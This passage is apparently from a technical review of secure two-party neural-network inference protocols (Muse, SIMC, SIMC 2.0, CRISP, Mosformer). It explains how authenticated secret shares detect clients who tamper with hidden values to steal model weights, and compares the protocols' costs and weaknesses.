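| Send a malformed ciphertext | The noise in the reply may reveal weights | A zero-knowledge proof that the ciphertext is valid |
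| Return altered output labels | None | Garbled circuits already prevent this in Delphi |

The check takes place before the client submits its input, so a cheating client never reaches the online phase.

Checking tags involves multiplying numbers that the parties hold only as shares. A standard tool for this is the *Beaver triple*, which consists of two random numbers a and b and their product ab, all shared in advance. To multiply u by v, the parties reveal u − a and v − b, which look random, and use the identity

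uv = ab + (u − a)b + (v − b)a + (u − a)(v − b).

Each party can compute its share of the right-hand side alone. Srinivasan and colleagues developed a way to generate triples 8 to 12.5 times faster than earlier methods. Even so, Xu and colleagues report that ReLU layers account for almost 99% of Muse's communication.

### SIMC: tags from circuit labels

*SIMC* (Chandran, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) keeps Muse's linear layers but gets the tags for the ReLU layers directly from the garbled circuit, which takes far less communication. This works because α times a single bit is either 0 or α.

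The circuit outputs x and ReLU(x) bit by bit. For each bit of x, the server picks a random number τ. It encrypts τ with the output label for 0 and τ + α with the output label for 1, and sends both ciphertexts. The client holds only one of the labels, so it can decrypt only one ciphertext. It gets τ if the bit is 0 and τ + α if the bit is 1, without learning which. The server keeps −τ as its share, so the two parties' shares add up to α times the bit.

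To get a tag for the whole number, each party multiplies its shares by 1, 2, 4 and so on, and adds the results. In the toy network, 2 is 0000010 in binary, so α enters the client's sum only through the second bit from the right, with weight 2. The parties' sums add up to 2 · 30 = 60, the correct tag. The same method gives shares of ReLU(x) and its tag.

This tag belongs to the number that actually entered the circuit, which makes cheating detectable. Xu and colleagues describe the full protocol, whose structure SIMC 2.0 shares with SIMC:

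1. At each linear layer after the first, the client encrypts its shares of the layer's input and of the input's tag. The server adds its own shares, multiplies both by W and returns masked results. The parties now hold shares of x and of its tag.
2. At each ReLU layer, the parties get shares of the output, of the output's tag, and of a second tag for x, made from the circuit's labels.
3. After the last layer, the server checks that the two tags for x agree at every ReLU, and that every later linear layer received an input that matched its tag.
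4. The server sends its share of the scores only if everything matches.

If the client adds δ before a ReLU, the second tag is α(x + δ) while the first is still αx. If the client adds to its share after the ReLU, the next layer's input no longer matches its tag. In both cases the client completes the run but never receives the altered scores.

The server checks all the values together by multiplying each difference by a random number and testing whether the sum is zero. Fang and colleagues write out this sum for CRISP, which uses the same kind of check, and show that any cheating turns it into a degree-3 polynomial in the key. Modulo a prime p, such a polynomial is zero for at most 3 keys. There is also a small chance that the random multipliers cancel the client's shifts, so a cheating client passes with probability at most about 4/p. For a 44-bit prime, this is less than one in 2 trillion,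 which is consistent with the 40 bits of statistical security (about one in a trillion) that Xu and colleagues state for SIMC 2.0.

### SIMC 2.0: smaller circuits and fewer rotations

SIMC 2.0 leaves the check as it is and reduces the cost of both kinds of layer.

The ReLU circuit in SIMC 2.0 outputs only the bits of x and the sign of x, written as 1 or 0. The parties then multiply x by the sign outside the circuit, using a Beaver triple. For example, let x be 15, so the sign is 1, and let a = 40 and b = 70, so that ab is 73 modulo 101. The parties reveal 15 − 40 = −25 and 1 − 70 = −69. The product is then 73 − 25 · 70 − 69 · 40 + 25 · 69 = −2,712, which is 15 modulo 101. Ghodsi and colleagues' faster ReLU also moves this multiplication out of the circuit, but it lets the client replace the numbers it supplies for the sign, whereas SIMC 2.0 puts a tag on the sign as well.

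Xu and colleagues' gate counts show that they made the circuit about one third smaller, from 249 to 161 resource-intensive gates, although they write that the reduction was about two thirds. The communication for one ReLU falls from 11.92 to 9.21 kilobytes.

SIMC 2.0 improves the linear layers more. Homomorphic encryption packs thousands of numbers into one ciphertext, and adding numbers in different positions requires slow operations called *rotations*. SIMC 2.0 avoids many rotations by returning the products to the client before summing them, each with its own random mask. The client then decrypts and sums the masked products while the server sums its masks, so neither does these additions under encryption. The two totals are shares of the result. For one large convolution, Xu and colleagues' methods reduced the number of rotations from 61,140 to 480 and the time from 79.9 to 4.6 seconds.

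### CRISP: no garbled circuits

Fang and colleagues replace the garbled circuits with *function secret sharing*, which splits a function into two function keys. Each party applies its function key to the same public number, and the two results add up to the function's value.

To compute a ReLU, the parties first hold shares of a random mask r. Each sends the other the sum of its shares of x and r, so both learn x + r, which reveals nothing about x. They then apply function keys that subtract r and compute the ReLU. A second pair of function keys gives shares of α · ReLU(x), and the parties calculate the tag of x from x + r without further messages. If the client sends a shifted number, this tag changes and no longer matches the one from the linear layer, as in SIMC. The online exchange takes only 64 bits per ReLU for 32-bit numbers.

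For the linear layers, CRISP uses an encryption scheme that works on complex numbers. It puts the value in the real part and the tag in the imaginary part, so one multiplication applies W to both. In the toy network with α = 30, the input (3, 4) becomes (3 + 90i, 4 + 120i). Multiplying this by the first row of W₁, (2, −1), gives 2 + 60i, so the hidden value is 2 and its tag is 60.

The design needs closer scrutiny because it relies on someone generating the function keys correctly. Fang and colleagues suggest a semi-trusted dealer, a trusted third party, or a two-party protocol secure against malicious parties. The last option needs no additional party but could be expensive, and the paper doesn't specify which option its cost figures are based on.

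#### A modulus that isn't prime

CRISP computes modulo a power of two, which makes some tags easy to guess. Suppose the modulus is 128 and the client shifts a value by 32. Whatever the key α is, 32α modulo 128 can only be 0, 32, 64 or 96, so the client guesses correctly one time in four. The odds are the same with 32-bit numbers when the client shifts a value by a quarter of the modulus, which is the best general size for silencing or bypassing a ReLU.

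Fang and colleagues recognise that the check is weaker with this kind of modulus, so they adopt a known remedy and compute with s extra bits. This makes a cheating client's chance of success 2^−s. But their experiments used 32-bit numbers throughout, so their measurements don't appear to account for the extra bits. Adding 40 bits would make the numbers more than twice as long.

The encryption scheme is also approximate, but the published protocol stops the run unless the combined difference is exactly zero. A working system would have to tolerate rounding errors in an honest client's tags, and the paper doesn't explain how to do this without letting a cheating client exploit the tolerance.

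#### A check that CRISP leaves out

CRISP builds on an earlier function secret sharing protocol that has an additional check against *selective failure*, in which a client tampers with a run so that it causes an error only for certain hidden values. The client then learns something from whether the run stops, much as a client using SEEK learns from whether a tie breaks. Fang and colleagues omit this check. They argue that the hidden condition, that all the values are zero, is very unlikely in a neural network, and that the final check catches wrong inputs anyway. Omitting it is safe only if tampered runs always stop. If they stopped only for some hidden values, the final check would itself reveal information.

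### SIMC with reusable circuits

Fang and colleagues also warn that SIMC can reveal hidden values if someone combines it with *reusable garbled circuits*, which process several inputs with the same labels. The problem comes from the first bit of each output label, which the client uses to pick the one of two ciphertexts it can open. The server assigns these position bits at random, so they reveal nothing about the values in a single run.

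If the labels stay the same over many runs, the position bits keep their meaning, and the client can start to decode them. For instance, a ReLU outputs 0 for every negative input, so a pattern of position bits that recurs often probably stands for 0. Once the client knows this pattern, it can read all of that ReLU's other outputs. A nonzero output equals the input, so the client can decode the input's bits as well.

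Each linear layer between two ReLU layers takes the first one's outputs as its inputs and passes its own outputs to the second. The client can therefore fit the linear layer's weights by linear regression, which kept the mean squared error below 0.0001 in Fang and colleagues' test. The client doesn't alter any shares in this attack, so SIMC's check would not detect it.

The attack depends on an optimisation that the basic SIMC protocol doesn't include. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that SIMC's security proof covers only the basic protocol, and they describe their finding as a potential compatibility issue. Their experiment tested the regression, and they don't report running SIMC with reusable circuits. The finding is a sound warning to anyone who modifies SIMC, but it doesn't break the published protocol. SIMC 2.0 uses position bits in the same way, so the warning should apply to it too.

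Other circuit optimisations would make SIMC fail rather than leak. Some remove the position bits, so the client would not know which ciphertext to open.

### What the protection costs

Each protocol reports its costs relative to a different baseline:

| Protocol | Baseline | Time | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse, online phase | Equivalent semi-honest protocol | 1.7 to 2.2 times as long | 1.4 times as much |
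| Muse, preprocessing | Delphi | About 2.2 times as long | 20 times as much |
| Muse | Earlier protocols secure against malicious clients | 13.4 to 21 times faster | 2 to 3.6 times less |
| SIMC | Muse | Up to 11.4 times faster | 23 to 29 times less |
| SIMC 2.0, six large image classifiers | SIMC | 2.1 to 4.4 times faster on a local network | 28% to 31% less |
| CRISP, online phase, two small networks | SIMC | 35% and 44% less | 94% and 72% less |

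Xu and colleagues and Fang and colleagues both say that Muse needs about 15 times as much computation and communication as Delphi, or more. The Muse slides support this for communication, but they show running time only about doubling. Muse might therefore be practical for an owner with a fast connection but too expensive for one who pays for traffic.

SIMC removes most of this extra traffic. With a 44-bit prime, Xu and colleagues' formulas give at least 190 kilobytes per ReLU for Muse and about 4 for SIMC, excluding the garbled gates. If Muse sends 20 times as much as Delphi and SIMC sends 23 to 29 times less than Muse, SIMC should send roughly as much as Delphi. Chandran and colleagues report that SIMC outperformed the best semi-honest system of its time. SIMC++, their version with a preprocessing phase, has an online phase as efficient as Muse's.

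CRISP's largest reduction in communication was 94%, on a 7-layer network, from 2,244 megabytes with SIMC to 136. The time on that network fell from 34.5 to 22.4 seconds, and nearly all of the remaining time went into the linear layers. The largest reduction in time, 44%, was on a 2-layer network. These tests simulated a fast local network. On a 100-megabit connection, sending the 7-layer network's data alone would take about 3 minutes with SIMC and 11 seconds with CRISP, so CRISP's advantage would be much greater.

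The measurements come from research prototypes. Srinivasan and colleagues warn that the Muse code lacks complete versions of several components needed for full security, although the omissions don't affect the benchmarks. Fang and colleagues, like the SIMC group, implemented the parts of their protocol separately rather than as one connected system.

### Transformers

According to Cheng, Xia and colleagues in *Mosformer*, no two-party protocol for transformers had this protection as of October 2025. They list seven such protocols, all semi-honest, and call malicious security in this setting an open problem. The 2026 protocols EncFormer and SecMoE are also semi-honest.

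Authenticated shares work for any arithmetic on shares, so the obstacle is overhead. Softmax, GELU and layer normalization need comparisons, divisions and square roots, each of which takes many smaller steps on shared values. Fang and colleagues point out that almost every step of CrypTFlow2's comparison protocol would need its own tag.

Mosformer avoids the two-party problem by splitting all inputs among three servers. The protocol remains secure if one server cheats, as long as the servers don't collude. They detect cheating by doing parts of the computation redundantly. An outside client that only submits an input and receives a result holds no shares between layers, so it can't make shifts. But the model's owner has to trust that the companies running the servers won't combine their shares of the weights. Cheng and colleagues ran BERT and GPT-2 with less than 2% loss of accuracy, and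 their online phase was 1.2 to 9 times faster than those of several semi-honest protocols.

### Query limits and noise

An owner who lacks the resources for authenticated shares could limit the number of queries or add noise to the scores, but neither measure stops a client from shifting hidden values.

A query limit alone does little against a client that sees the scores, because the client can split its runs among several accounts. The limit is more useful with authenticated shares, which restrict the attacker to black-box methods. At 1,000 runs a day, recovering the 784-128-1 network from one account would take about 100 days with shifts and 8 years without them.

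Noise works best against attackers who depend on small differences between scores. Xue and colleagues tested it against a client that changes an image step by step to cause a wrong prediction. Their defence cut the attack's success rate by about 92% and increased the number of queries it needed more than tenfold. The client compares the scores from two queries to see whether a change helped, and the noise can reverse the result. If each score has noise with a standard deviation of 10, a true difference of 1 appears with the wrong sign 47% of the time.

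A client that steals weights can avoid this problem by using larger shifts, whereas the client that manipulates images has to keep its changes small. Noise would probably hinder SEEK more, because SEEK looks for the point where a tie just breaks. Xue and colleagues did not test their defence against either way of stealing weights, so their results are not evidence that noise protects a model.

### What a client can do without altering its shares

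Authenticated shares don't stop black-box extraction or the search for images the network misclassifies, because both use only honest runs, in which every tag is correct. An owner can make extraction harder by returning labels instead of scores. This helps more once the shares are authenticated, because without authentication a client can make shifts and use SEEK, which should need thousands of times fewer queries on a deep network than black-box extraction from labels.
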